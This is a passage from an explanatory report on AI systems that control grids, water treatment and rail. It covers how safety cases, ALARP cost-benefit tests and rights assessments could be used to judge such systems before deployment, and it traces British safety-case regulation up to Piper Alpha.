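# Safety cases and rights assessments for AI that controls critical infrastructure

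## What control decisions do AI systems make in grids, water and transport?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot go long without, such as electricity grids, water supply, railways and roads. Machines have controlled parts of these systems for more than a century, and nearly all of them follow rules that engineers wrote. More recently, some operators have given some of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Switzerland's grid company lets an AI tool call up the energy that keeps supply and demand in balance, and South Korea's state water company uses AI to set the chemical doses in drinking water. Errors in these tasks can affect the public quickly, so before AI takes them over, someone has to decide what proof to require.

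### The control loop

Most automatic control has the same four parts. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, an actuator carries out the correction, and the process changes in response. Then the sensor measures again.

In drinking water treatment, for example, a probe measures how much chlorine remains in the water after treatment. If the reading is below the target, the controller speeds up a dosing pump. A little later the chlorine level rises, the probe reads higher and the controller slows the pump. But if the probe drifts and reads too low, the controller will keep adding chlorine until the faulty reading matches the target, and the display will look normal while the water contains too much chlorine.

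A control function is a task whose output changes the physical process, such as setting a pump's speed. Forecasting tomorrow's water demand is not a control function, even if the operator relies heavily on the forecast. A learned controller is a model that performs a control function and whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. When a conventional chlorine controller raises the dose, the engineer who built it can point to the rule responsible. A learned controller usually has no such rule, so its engineer can point only to the training data, the training method and test results.

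### Four degrees of involvement

AI can take part in this work at four levels of autonomy. At the first, the system makes forecasts and people decide how to respond. At the second, it recommends an action, which the operator may carry out or ignore. At the third, it prepares an action and executes it once the operator approves. At the fourth, it acts alone while the operator monitors it.

Human approval of an automated recommendation is a stronger check when the operator has time to review it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes air traffic flow planning that takes place up to seven days before the flights, which leaves ample time for review. A grid operator dealing with a sudden imbalance doesn't have that time, so their approval may add little to what the system would have done on its own.

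Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also distinguish four modes of oversight and match them to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, risk level and severity of consequences. They favour limited autonomy because, they argue, AI systems cope with uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggle with cascading failures and crises that fall outside the assumptions of their training. If they are right, a system's good record in normal operation is weak evidence of how it will perform in a crisis.

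### Electricity

Much of the AI in power companies is at the first degree. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Inconsistent outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

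The Dutch transmission operator TenneT has reached the second degree with a tool called GridOptions. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage network and deals daily with congestion, which occurs when a line nears its capacity. Operators can pay generators to change their output, or they can reroute power by changing the switches in a substation. Switching is cheap, but the right combination is hard to find, and operators have made little use of it. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) credits GridOptions with showing that even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%.

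GridOptions does no switching itself, and the operator keeps full control. It searches for plans and gives the operator several, with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this design is meant to keep operators from blindly accepting the tool's advice or rejecting all of it. They call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, and describe the use of such tools there as "still in its infancy". *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written at TenneT (Koster, 2025), also places GridOptions in an assistance mode, in which information flows only from tool to operator. If the tool stopped, operators would return to their own experience and simulations. The more likely danger is that a busy operator accepts a poor plan.

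Researchers have also tried to train models to choose switching actions themselves, often by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, these models often learn to do nothing, because the grid's normal layout is satisfactory most of the time and better layouts are rare. Such a controller could make no mistakes in a long trial without overloads and still be useless when a line does overload.

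Switzerland has automated grid balancing to the highest degree. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to hold the grid at 50 hertz. When they don't, Swissgrid, the national transmission operator, calls on contracted power plants or consumers to make up the difference. This "control energy" comes in primary, secondary and tertiary forms, according to how quickly it must be available (Swissgrid, 2025). An AI tool now forecasts the imbalance, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without an operator's involvement.

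The tool began as several master's theses and then gave advice on a screen. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on Swissgrid's blog, Steiner writes that control room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and that Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025 the team turned the tool into an autopilot and put it into live operation. The project manager says this required management attention, momentum and a common goal. The post does not mention safety tests, but a company blog would not usually cover them.

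Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the autopilot's results. *Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid's project page, explains that the company uses manually activated reserve first and keeps the automatic reserve for critical situations. If the autopilot activated too little, the shortfall would therefore draw on the automatic reserve before it threatened the frequency. The page mentions no separate fallback for the AI itself. Swissgrid also refers to the tool's "successful practical use as a pilot application", so the distinction between trial and deployment is unclear even for a system that makes live decisions.

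### Water

The fullest public account of an AI system acting alone is *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a set of slides from the Korea Water Resources Corporation (K-water) about its treatment plant at Hwaseong. The slides describe a complete control loop. Sensors send live measurements to a database, and every one to five minutes the models compute new settings for valves, dosing rates and equipment schedules. New measurements feed the next round of calculations. The system covers eight treatment processes, from the intake to filtration and ozone.

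In chemical dosing, for example, the software measures the temperature, acidity, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity of the incoming water and sorts it into one of ten types. Separate models handle conditions such as heavy rain, high turbidity or excess algae. A regression model, which estimates a quantity from past data, then predicts the right dose, and the system injects it. These models are learned controllers because K-water builds them from one to three years of each plant's records. Operators used to set the dose using laboratory tests, reference tables and experience, and according to Shin, they needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

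Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025), a report on a visit in October 2024, also describes the plant as in full operation with minimal human involvement in the dosing rates. The plant has a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day and 25 employees, who work shifts in teams of four. These employees and the older human-operated systems onto which K-water built the AI are the main backup if the AI fails. Shin's slides show no independent protection, meaning a separate device that would bring the process to a safe state whatever the controller did. The plant may well have such a device, but whether it does is among the first things to ask about an automatic chlorine dose.

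K-water's results mostly concern money and materials, and they vary by source. Shin reports a 4% cut in chemicals for the early development stage. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports 14%, and a World Economic Forum award citation in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* reports 19%. The baselines may differ. None of these figures shows how often the dose left its permitted range, which a safety assessor would want to know. The extent of the rollout is also uncertain. Shin's slides present the system as established at 43 plants, while Blue Dot Network projects the savings from expanding to 43 plants.

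The certification case study also lists as a benefit that the plant adjusts automatically to turbid water after heavy rain, so operators no longer need to intervene manually in a crisis. This is an improvement if the models were trained on enough storms. One to three years of data may include few, so Sharma and Pursiainen's warning about events outside the training assumptions is relevant here.

Other Korean projects are at earlier stages. In December 2025 a national research institute announced that it had demonstrated autonomous treatment control, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. Busan plans autonomous operation at its waterworks, with construction due to start in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029.

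### Rail and road

On the German railway, AI advises the dispatchers who decide which train waits and which goes first when trains run late. A signal setter then carries out the decision. Zieger and Richta (2025) present an assistant called ADA-PMB, which DB InfraGO, the company in charge of the German tracks, was piloting at the time. It recommends a solution for all the trains in an area at once, so that fixing one conflict does not create another further down the line. It mainly uses mathematical optimisation, combined with other AI methods.

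The dispatcher can reject an AI system's recommended train order. On a conventional railway, a separate safety system called the interlocking also prevents signals from clearing two conflicting routes, regardless of who or what proposed the train order. A bad recommendation should therefore cause a delay rather than a collision. Few AI systems elsewhere have such an old and well-understood safeguard against the worst outcome.

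Trains can run without a driver or a learned controller. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, notes that fully automated trains have run for years in closed systems such as the Nuremberg metro, while autonomous trucks in Germany are still in the pilot phase. The trucks under test are meant to reach "Level 4", at which a vehicle drives itself within defined conditions and no human needs to take over. Each system would control only its own truck, not the road network. DLR has also demonstrated the control of trains and trucks from a remote centre, which could serve as a fallback as long as the radio link works.

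### Three kinds of harm

A failure in any of these systems can cause physical injury or damage, for example by putting too much chlorine in the water, allowing two trains onto the same section of track or overheating a transformer. It can also cut off an essential service without damaging anything, as when a controller shuts down a working treatment plant as a precaution. Losing power can injure a patient on a ventilator at home, and losing water can harm patients in a hospital. Switching off when in doubt is therefore a poor general rule for infrastructure, although it works well for a factory press.

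Unfair treatment is harder to see, because the system may be working as its designers intended. Suppose a dispatching system minimises the total delay of all passengers. Whenever a full express and a half-empty branch-line train compete for a track, the branch-line train waits. Each decision is defensible, but over a year the same villages bear most of the delay. The developers of ADA-PMB have considered a version of this problem, and Richta lists freedom from discrimination among the aims of its overall solution. A similar pattern could arise in water. K-water's energy software runs the pumps to the minimum pressure that the reservoirs require. If a similar system left too small a margin, customers on the highest ground would probably notice the low pressure first.

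Engineers have good defences against the first kind of harm. For example, a separate sensor can shut off a dosing pump when the chlorine level passes a limit. No comparable device detects that one district has lost power first in every shortage for five years, so somebody has to collect outage figures by district and compare them.

### Adoption and safeguards

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that the United States is adopting AI in critical infrastructure faster than it can guard against the risks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, published their study on December 3, 2026, after a year of research. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher now. A failed control system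 at a utility may leave people without power or water, whereas a failed model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert.

They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. That would weaken the protection on which both Swissgrid and K-water rely. They also point out that AI itself depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power and water. If a grid needs AI to stay stable, the two could therefore fail together. They want remedies in place soon, before changing course becomes too expensive.

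Wilden's reporting partly contradicts this, describing utilities that hold back because they cannot audit what the AI does. Both accounts could be true of different companies, or of different departments in the same one. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, supports the Carnegie account, arguing that AI is moving from supporting roles into the control loop and that pressure from boards and investors is leaving less time for testing. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems, and he names no plant where this has happened. His practical advice is still sound. He recommends that operators keep the ability to run without AI, in case a supplier fails or withdraws its product, and record enough data to find out afterwards what went wrong.

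Claims about generative and agentic AI (language models that write text or carry out multi-step tasks) deserve even more caution. Lee mentions companies "exploring" such agents in battery, solar and wind farms. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's report on a 2026 industry panel, presents AI as the obvious way to relieve overstretched grid operators, but acknowledges that one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. Neither source shows that such an agent already runs part of a grid. The documented cases of AI acting alone in live operation are narrower: a choice of reserve energy in Switzerland and a set of treatment processes in Korea.

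Two established methods could test systems like these before they go into operation. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator usually has to make the argument, and a regulator or independent assessor checks it for flaws. A rights assessment examines whose rights a system may affect, how severely, and what will prevent or remedy the harm. It begins with the people who depend on the service, including the few it may serve badly even when its average performance is good.

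## How does a safety case argue that a system is safe enough?

The argument in a safety case explains why the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe enough, and it is the easiest part to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example from work on advanced AI models, where a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument. Test results can't support that claim unless someone also explains why a system that passed the tests could not carry out an attack they left out.

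Take an imaginary waterworks that treats river water for 200,000 people. Its operator wants an AI model to set the chlorine dose, much as K-water already lets AI set chemical doses at Hwaseong. To make a safety case, the operator's engineers define the system and its setting, list the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. Then they break the overall claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and write down their assumptions and doubts. (Every figure for this waterworks is illustrative.)

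Feakins and colleagues stress that work on a safety case should begin with the first design and continue until the system is taken out of service. Engineers who write the case only at the end risk producing "paper safety", a document that justifies decisions the organisation has already made.

### Defining the system and finding the hazards

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the process as aircraft engineers practise it. It starts with the environment, which for the waterworks means the river, the pipes, the pumps, the probes and how often they fail, the operators on the night shift and the people who drink the water. The same AI model could be harmless when it forecasts chlorine demand and dangerous when it drives a pump, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing where it will work. For this reason, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft,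 engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Likewise, the operator would learn little about the safety of the waterworks from a supplier's certificate for the dosing model.

The engineers then state what the system must achieve, such as keeping chlorine at the outlet between an upper and a lower limit, and look for hazards, which are conditions of the system that can lead to harm. The main hazards here are too much chlorine in the water, which can poison people, and too little, which can leave germs alive. Each has several possible causes. A probe may drift and read too low, the river may carry something that never appeared in the training data, or a pump may stick.

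For each hazard, the engineers write a safety requirement, such as that no single fault may send water with too much chlorine to customers. They also check whether their remedies create new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which can itself fail and do damage. Similarly, a device that stops the chlorine pump may trip by mistake and let undisinfected water through. The engineers repeat this analysis until they find no new hazards.

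Mistakes at this stage are the most dangerous. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, software-related crashes of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and none from software that failed to meet its requirements. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the developers had not properly addressed the failure of a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. A chlorine controller that relies on one probe has the same weakness, even if its code is flawless.

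Engineers cannot study every possible storm. Nuclear engineers instead choose the worst events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and call these the "design basis". A waterworks might choose the muddiest river water on record together with the loss of one probe. Anything worse needs a recovery plan. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be hard to choose a set of events that covers enough of what could go wrong with AI, since a model can fail on inputs that look ordinary to people.

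### The top claim and its parts

The operator's top claim might be: "The AI dosing system is acceptably safe to set chlorine doses at this waterworks when the river water is within the recorded quality range and two trained operators are on shift." If the operator later draws water from a different river, the claim no longer applies.

The operator should define "acceptably safe" exactly before collecting results, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose a standard that the results already meet. In Britain the term usually means that the risk is below certain limits and as low as reasonably practicable. The engineers can then divide the top claim into five sub-claims.

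| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found every credible way in which dosing could harm customers. | Records of hazard workshops, accident reports from other waterworks, an outside review | The plant matches the drawings. |
| For river water in the stated range, the AI keeps chlorine between the two limits. | Tests on past data, a trial in which operators still set the dose, tests with deliberate faults | The river will behave as it has in the records. |
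| If chlorine passes the upper limit, an independent shut-off stops the pump and closes the outlet. | A design review and live tests of the shut-off | The shut-off and the AI share no probe, power supply or network. |
| Operators can notice a failure and take over before unsafe water leaves the works. | Timed drills, including some at night | Staff keep a skill that they rarely use. |
| The remaining risk is tolerable, and no further measure is reasonably practicable. | An estimate of the risk and a comparison of costs and benefits | The estimated accident rates are roughly right. |

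The claim about the AI's own behaviour is the hardest to support. Engineers normally show that software is safe by understanding how it works in every circumstance, but Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They think testing a model from the outside, as developers do now, gives very low confidence. They propose a "guard", a simple and thoroughly checked device that monitors the process and steps in when the process leaves safe limits. Operators keep nuclear reactors safe by watching a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without modelling every detail of the core. Similarly, checking whether the water contains too much chlorine is much easier than working out the right dose.

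A guard also lets the engineers estimate how often harm will occur. Suppose the AI would cause a serious overdose once in ten years, and the shut-off fails one time in ten. Multiplying these rates predicts that overdosed water will reach customers once in a hundred years, but only if the two failures are independent. If one overdose in five comes from a faulty probe that the shut-off also reads, the shut-off will miss all of those and a tenth of the rest. It will then fail in 28% of overdoses, and overdosed water will reach customers about once in 36 years.

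### Two ways to draw the argument

A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, so engineers often draw its argument as a diagram. The two usual notations are claims-argument-evidence and Goal Structuring Notation.

In claims-argument-evidence, every claim is a statement that can be true or false. For example, engineers may claim that the shut-off keeps overdosed water from customers. They draw an argument node below this claim, which gives their reason for dividing it: the shut-off works if it detects the overdose, acts before the water leaves the plant, and cannot fail for the same reason as the AI. Each condition becomes a smaller claim with its own argument. Evidence, such as a report on fifty live tests, supports the claims at the bottom.

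Goal Structuring Notation uses different names and shapes for much the same elements. A claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the engineers have divided the goal, and a "solution", drawn as a circle, refers to the evidence. Other symbols show context, assumptions and justifications. The engineers would write the permitted range of river quality beside the top goal as context, and "the shut-off has its own probe" beside the lower goal as an assumption. A small diamond under a goal means that the argument for it is unfinished.

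The choice between them matters less than whether the engineers make their assumptions easy for a reviewer to find. A reviewer who sees "the shut-off has its own probe" in the diagram can inspect the pipework to check.

### ALARP and the limits of tolerable risk

The sub-claim about remaining risk depends on a legal test. British law generally requires organisations to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats this as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

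The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 mining case. The Court of Appeal held that the term is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that this weights the decision in favour of safety, because the duty holder (the organisation legally responsible for the risk) must adopt a measure unless it can show such a disproportion. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

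Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. Where there is recognised good practice, HSE expects duty holders to follow it or show that their alternative works at least as well. A new technology may have little or no relevant good practice. The duty holder then follows any that applies, asks what more it could do, and compares the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. This will often be necessary for an AI that doses drinking water, but not for the pumps, probes and valves around it.

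ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. If every remedy for a very dangerous process were extremely expensive, the cost test would allow the process to continue. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore places ALARP within a framework of three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Risks in the middle region are tolerable if they are ALARP. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and the regulator does not usually ask for further reductions, though the duty holder must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

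For workers, the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable is an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, it is 1 in 10,000. For both groups, an annual risk of 1 in a million or lower is broadly acceptable. These figures are still current. When the UK government announced reforms of nuclear regulation in March 2026, it said it was not reviewing the framework.

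HSE describes the limits as guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", because the risks in most industries are far below them. In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying. An AI controller that only just met the limit for workers would expose them to a risk many times higher than construction workers faced that year.

An average can also hide a concentrated risk. Suppose without a shut-off the waterworks would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, or one every hundred years. Spread evenly over 200,000 customers, that gives each person an annual risk of 1 in 20 million, well inside the broadly acceptable region. But if the whole risk falls on the 2,000 people nearest the works, who receive the water before it mixes with other supplies, each of them has an annual risk of 1 in 200,000, which is in the tolerable region, where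 the operator has to show that the risk is ALARP.

The same 0.01 deaths a year could also come from an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The waterworks would be at this limit. HSE developed the criterion for major industrial sites and cautions against applying it to very different risks, so it can only be a rough guide for drinking water. Still, an operator who reported only the average risk per customer would miss the risk of a disaster.

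HSE recognises this difficulty in gas safety. In the late 1990s the average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and exposing their tenants, who were often young, to a much higher risk.

### Does the waterworks have to fit the shut-off?

Suppose the operator has not yet fitted the independent shut-off and wants to know whether it must. With the device, expected deaths would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 a year. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.18 deaths:

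(0.01 − 0.001) × 20 = 0.18

If each death prevented is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £360,000, and in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the operator would refuse to pay more. The ALARP test allows for a "disproportion factor". According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, a measure is not worth doing if it costs more than its benefit multiplied by this factor. With a factor of 10, the operator would find it hard to justify refusing a shut-off that costs less than £3.6 million.

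HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, now puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost production. The figure is for deaths at work, so it is only an approximation for people who drink the water.

HSE also expects analysts to discount future benefits, because people prefer benefits sooner. The effective rate for health and safety is 1.5% a year, lower than the usual 3.5%, because HSE assumes people will value safety more as they grow richer. The table shows how these changes affect the maximum the operator could have to pay.

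| Value of a prevented death | Benefit over 20 years | Ceiling with a factor of 2 | Ceiling with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000,000, without discounting | £360,000 | £720,000 | £3,600,000 |
| £2,264,000, without discounting | £408,000 | £815,000 | £4,075,000 |
| £2,264,000, discounted at 1.5% | £355,000 | £710,000 | £3,550,000 |

The choice of factor matters far more than the value of a life or the discount rate. HSE has no formula for it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. HSE's nuclear inspectors have used a rule of thumb that goes back to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high, and for workers it is up to 3. The waterworks could argue for 2, since the average customer's risk is tiny. An inspector could reply that HSE also tells duty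 holders to consider how severe a major accident could be, and that a mass poisoning would justify a factor closer to 10. The factor chosen would decide whether the waterworks had to buy a £2 million device.

Suppose a cheaper shut-off costs £200,000 to install and £20,000 a year to maintain. Over 20 years, discounted at 3.5%, the total cost is about £494,000, or 1.4 times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the operator has to install it even if the disproportion factor is only 2.

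These sums depend on the assumed accident rate. If the AI would cause a serious overdose once a century instead of once a decade, the benefit falls to about £36,000, and the operator could refuse the same £494,000 device even with a factor of 10. Nobody has a long accident record for a newly installed learned controller, so the operator could reach either answer by choosing a rate that looks reasonable. HSE recommends testing how the result changes when the assumptions change, particularly when a duty holder is using the analysis to avoid a measure, and a reviewer should ask for that test first.

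The operator must also count any harm that the shut-off causes. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, gives the example of a company that stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of a large tank. This protects the neighbours but puts the workers who change the drums at greater risk, and the company has to subtract that added risk from the benefit. If false alarms at the waterworks interrupted the supply and caused 0.002 expected deaths a year, the shut-off would prevent a net 0.14 deaths over 20 years instead of 0.18. The operator could reduce this harm by storing enough treated water to last through a false alarm.

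HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument in an ALARP decision, or as a reason to fall below existing good practice. If independent shut-offs are recognised good practice for chlorine dosing, the operator has to fit one or provide equal protection, whatever the analysis shows. Using an AI to control the pump would not justify removing the shut-off.

### Recording doubt and confidence

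A team that has spent two years on a system wants it to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of safety cases, and they have developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0 to counter them.

It limits the argument to five kinds of step, all of which the waterworks would need. "Concretion" makes a vague claim exact, for instance by replacing "safe chlorine level" with two limits in milligrams per litre. "Substitution" replaces a claim with another that supports it, as when engineers argue that a shut-off will work in the plant because it works on a test rig. "Decomposition" divides a claim into parts, and "calculation" derives one figure from others, such as the rate at which overdosed water reaches customers. "Evidence incorporation" attaches a test result or other evidence to the claim it directly supports.

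Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger claim must be true. The engineers state any extra condition this requires as a "side-claim". For example, when they multiply the failure rates of the AI and the shut-off, they need the side-claim that the two fail independently. Without it, the conclusion could be false even if the calculation is correct.

Anyone can then attach a "defeater", a claim that expresses a doubt about part of the argument. A reviewer of the chlorine case might write: "The shut-off responds only to too much chlorine. If the AI doses too little, only the operators can stop untreated water." This is a gap in the five sub-claims above. The engineers could answer it by adding an alarm and a valve that respond to low chlorine, or the operator could accept the risk openly. They may not leave it unanswered in a finished case. Bloomfield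 and Rushby recommend keeping defeaters on file even after the engineers have answered them, so later reviewers can see that someone has already considered the same doubt.

Engineers can also build the whole case using "eliminative argumentation", in which they start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. This gives a team that wants approval a reason to look for problems.

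Assurance 2.0 also requires engineers to separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. For example, they may have measured that a probe read within limits for 60 days and want to conclude that the AI keeps chlorine within limits. That conclusion does not follow if the AI and the engineers were reading the same faulty probe. Samples that staff test by hand in a laboratory would provide the missing evidence.

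They must also ask how much a result should change their minds. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that the AI can handle storms. They run a trial in a dry month and it passes. A controller that can handle storms would pass such a trial 99% of the time, but one that can't would pass 98% of the time, so their estimate should stay at about 50%. Then they test the AI on records of 20 storms, which contain far less data than the dry month. If a controller that can handle storms has a 95% chance of passing this test and one that can't has a 20% chance, a pass should raise their estimate to 83%.

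The finished case should give separate judgements of how safe the system is and how sure the engineers are of that. For example, they might conclude that overdosed water will reach customers less than once in a hundred years and say that they are 95% confident, meaning they expect to be wrong about one such conclusion in twenty. If the possible harm is severe and the confidence is low, more documentation won't help. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend changing the design instead, for instance by adding a guard or a second controller that another team has developed separately. They think a second controller probably makes a system safer, but they doubt that anyone can show by how much, since two models may fail on the same input.

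Assurance 2.0 requires an argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that the reviewers cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. An argument about a shut-off with one probe and one valve might meet that standard, but it is difficult to see how one about a learned controller's behaviour in all river conditions could. The chlorine case would therefore have to rely mostly on the shut-off and the operators.

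### What remains a matter of judgement

A safety case, however well structured, cannot determine how much risk the public should bear. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question that depends on who takes the risk and who benefits. People seem to tolerate road deaths more readily than deaths in trains or aircraft, and Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. If the public feels the same way about automatic dosing, an AI that only matches the operators' safety record may not be safe enough.

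Even the legal test is in dispute. In 2011, in Baker v Quantum, a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The law firm Burges Salmon reports that a government taskforce on nuclear regulation took up this criticism in 2025 and proposed asking only whether a measure is proportionate to the risk. In March 2026 the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for nuclear employers, to consult by the summer and to complete any changes by the end of the year. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on September 30 that some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

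The reform concerns nuclear sites, so the test from Edwards would still apply to the waterworks. But if the proposed test spread to other industries, the operator might be able to refuse the £494,000 shut-off, because it costs more than the £355,000 benefit.

The list of hazards also depends on judgement, since no test can show that it is complete. HSE warns that accident statistics from a small sample or a short period can leave out representative accidents, while those from a long period may include accidents that no longer resemble the present risk. The first problem is serious for a controller trained on one to three years of plant records. HSE also does not accept a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. The best protection against an incomplete list is to involve people who know different parts of the system, such as the technician who cleans the probes and the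 operator who was on shift during the last flood.

Reviewers must also judge how strong each inference is, and a long document can make that harder. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases are too detailed and wants duty holders to own and understand them, instead of paying consultants to satisfy the regulator. Shorter cases would be easier to challenge, but a team could shorten one by cutting its assumptions and doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the full argument and have the evaluators explain in a brief "sentencing statement" why, and under what conditions, they trust the system. At the waterworks, the night shift should be able to learn from this statement which river conditions the case covers and when to switch the AI off.

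## Where do regulators require safety cases, and have they made industries safer?

British regulators require a safety case before anyone may run a nuclear site, an offshore oil or gas installation, or a gas network. Large chemical plants must submit a similar document. Railways needed safety cases from 1994 until 2006, when the government introduced a lighter system. Operators of electricity grids and water supplies have no equivalent duty. Official evaluations suggest that safety cases changed how companies manage safety, but the evaluations could not show how many deaths the cases prevented.

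### Nuclear sites and chemical plants

In 1957 a reactor fire at Windscale spread radioactive material over northern England, and two years later Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites. The standard licence now has 36 conditions, one of which requires the operator to produce safety cases for the whole life of the site, from design to decommissioning.

The rules for chemical plants also followed accidents. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. The European Community responded with a directive on major accidents, which Britain put into law in 1984. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, written when he headed HSE's offshore division, Barrell explains that these rules only required operators to give the regulator certain information, not to demonstrate that their plants were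 safe.

Britain tightened the rules in 1999. Operators of the largest sites must now show in a "safety report" that they have taken all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The authorities examine the report and must stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient, but they do not formally accept the report as they would an offshore safety case.

### Offshore safety before Piper Alpha

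Britain's offshore industry began with almost no safety law. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how the government issued licences for the North Sea in the 1960s and told companies to follow an industry code of practice. The code had no legal force, and the minister's only way to penalise a company for ignoring it seems to have been to revoke its whole licence. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem, which BP operated, sank and 13 people died.

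The inquiry into the sinking recommended detailed legal rules, and in 1971 Parliament passed an act that allowed ministers to write them. Officials did not finish the rules until 1980, when the Piper field had been producing for four years. The last regulations covered well control, which prevents oil and gas from bursting out of a well.

Onshore, by contrast, Britain was moving toward goal-based regulation, in which the law sets the result and the operator chooses and justifies the means. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported that the country had too much safety law, that much of it was irrelevant to real problems, and that it made safety look like the government's job. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which relies on the goal-based approach.

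The offshore industry ended up with parts of both systems. The Department of Energy enforced them, although it also issued the licences to explore and drill. Paterson considers this arrangement at least untidy and possibly incoherent.

### Piper Alpha and the case for goals

On July 6, 1988, a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. Workers had used equipment that was still under maintenance. A permit system should have warned them, but it had failed, particularly in passing information between shifts. Gas escaped and exploded. The explosion disabled emergency systems, including fire control, and two neighbouring platforms that shared Piper Alpha's pipelines kept pumping oil and gas, which fed the fires.

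Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. He found that the operator, Occidental, was unprepared for a major emergency and often ignored its own safety arrangements. He also called the government's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The main one was that every installation should have a safety case.

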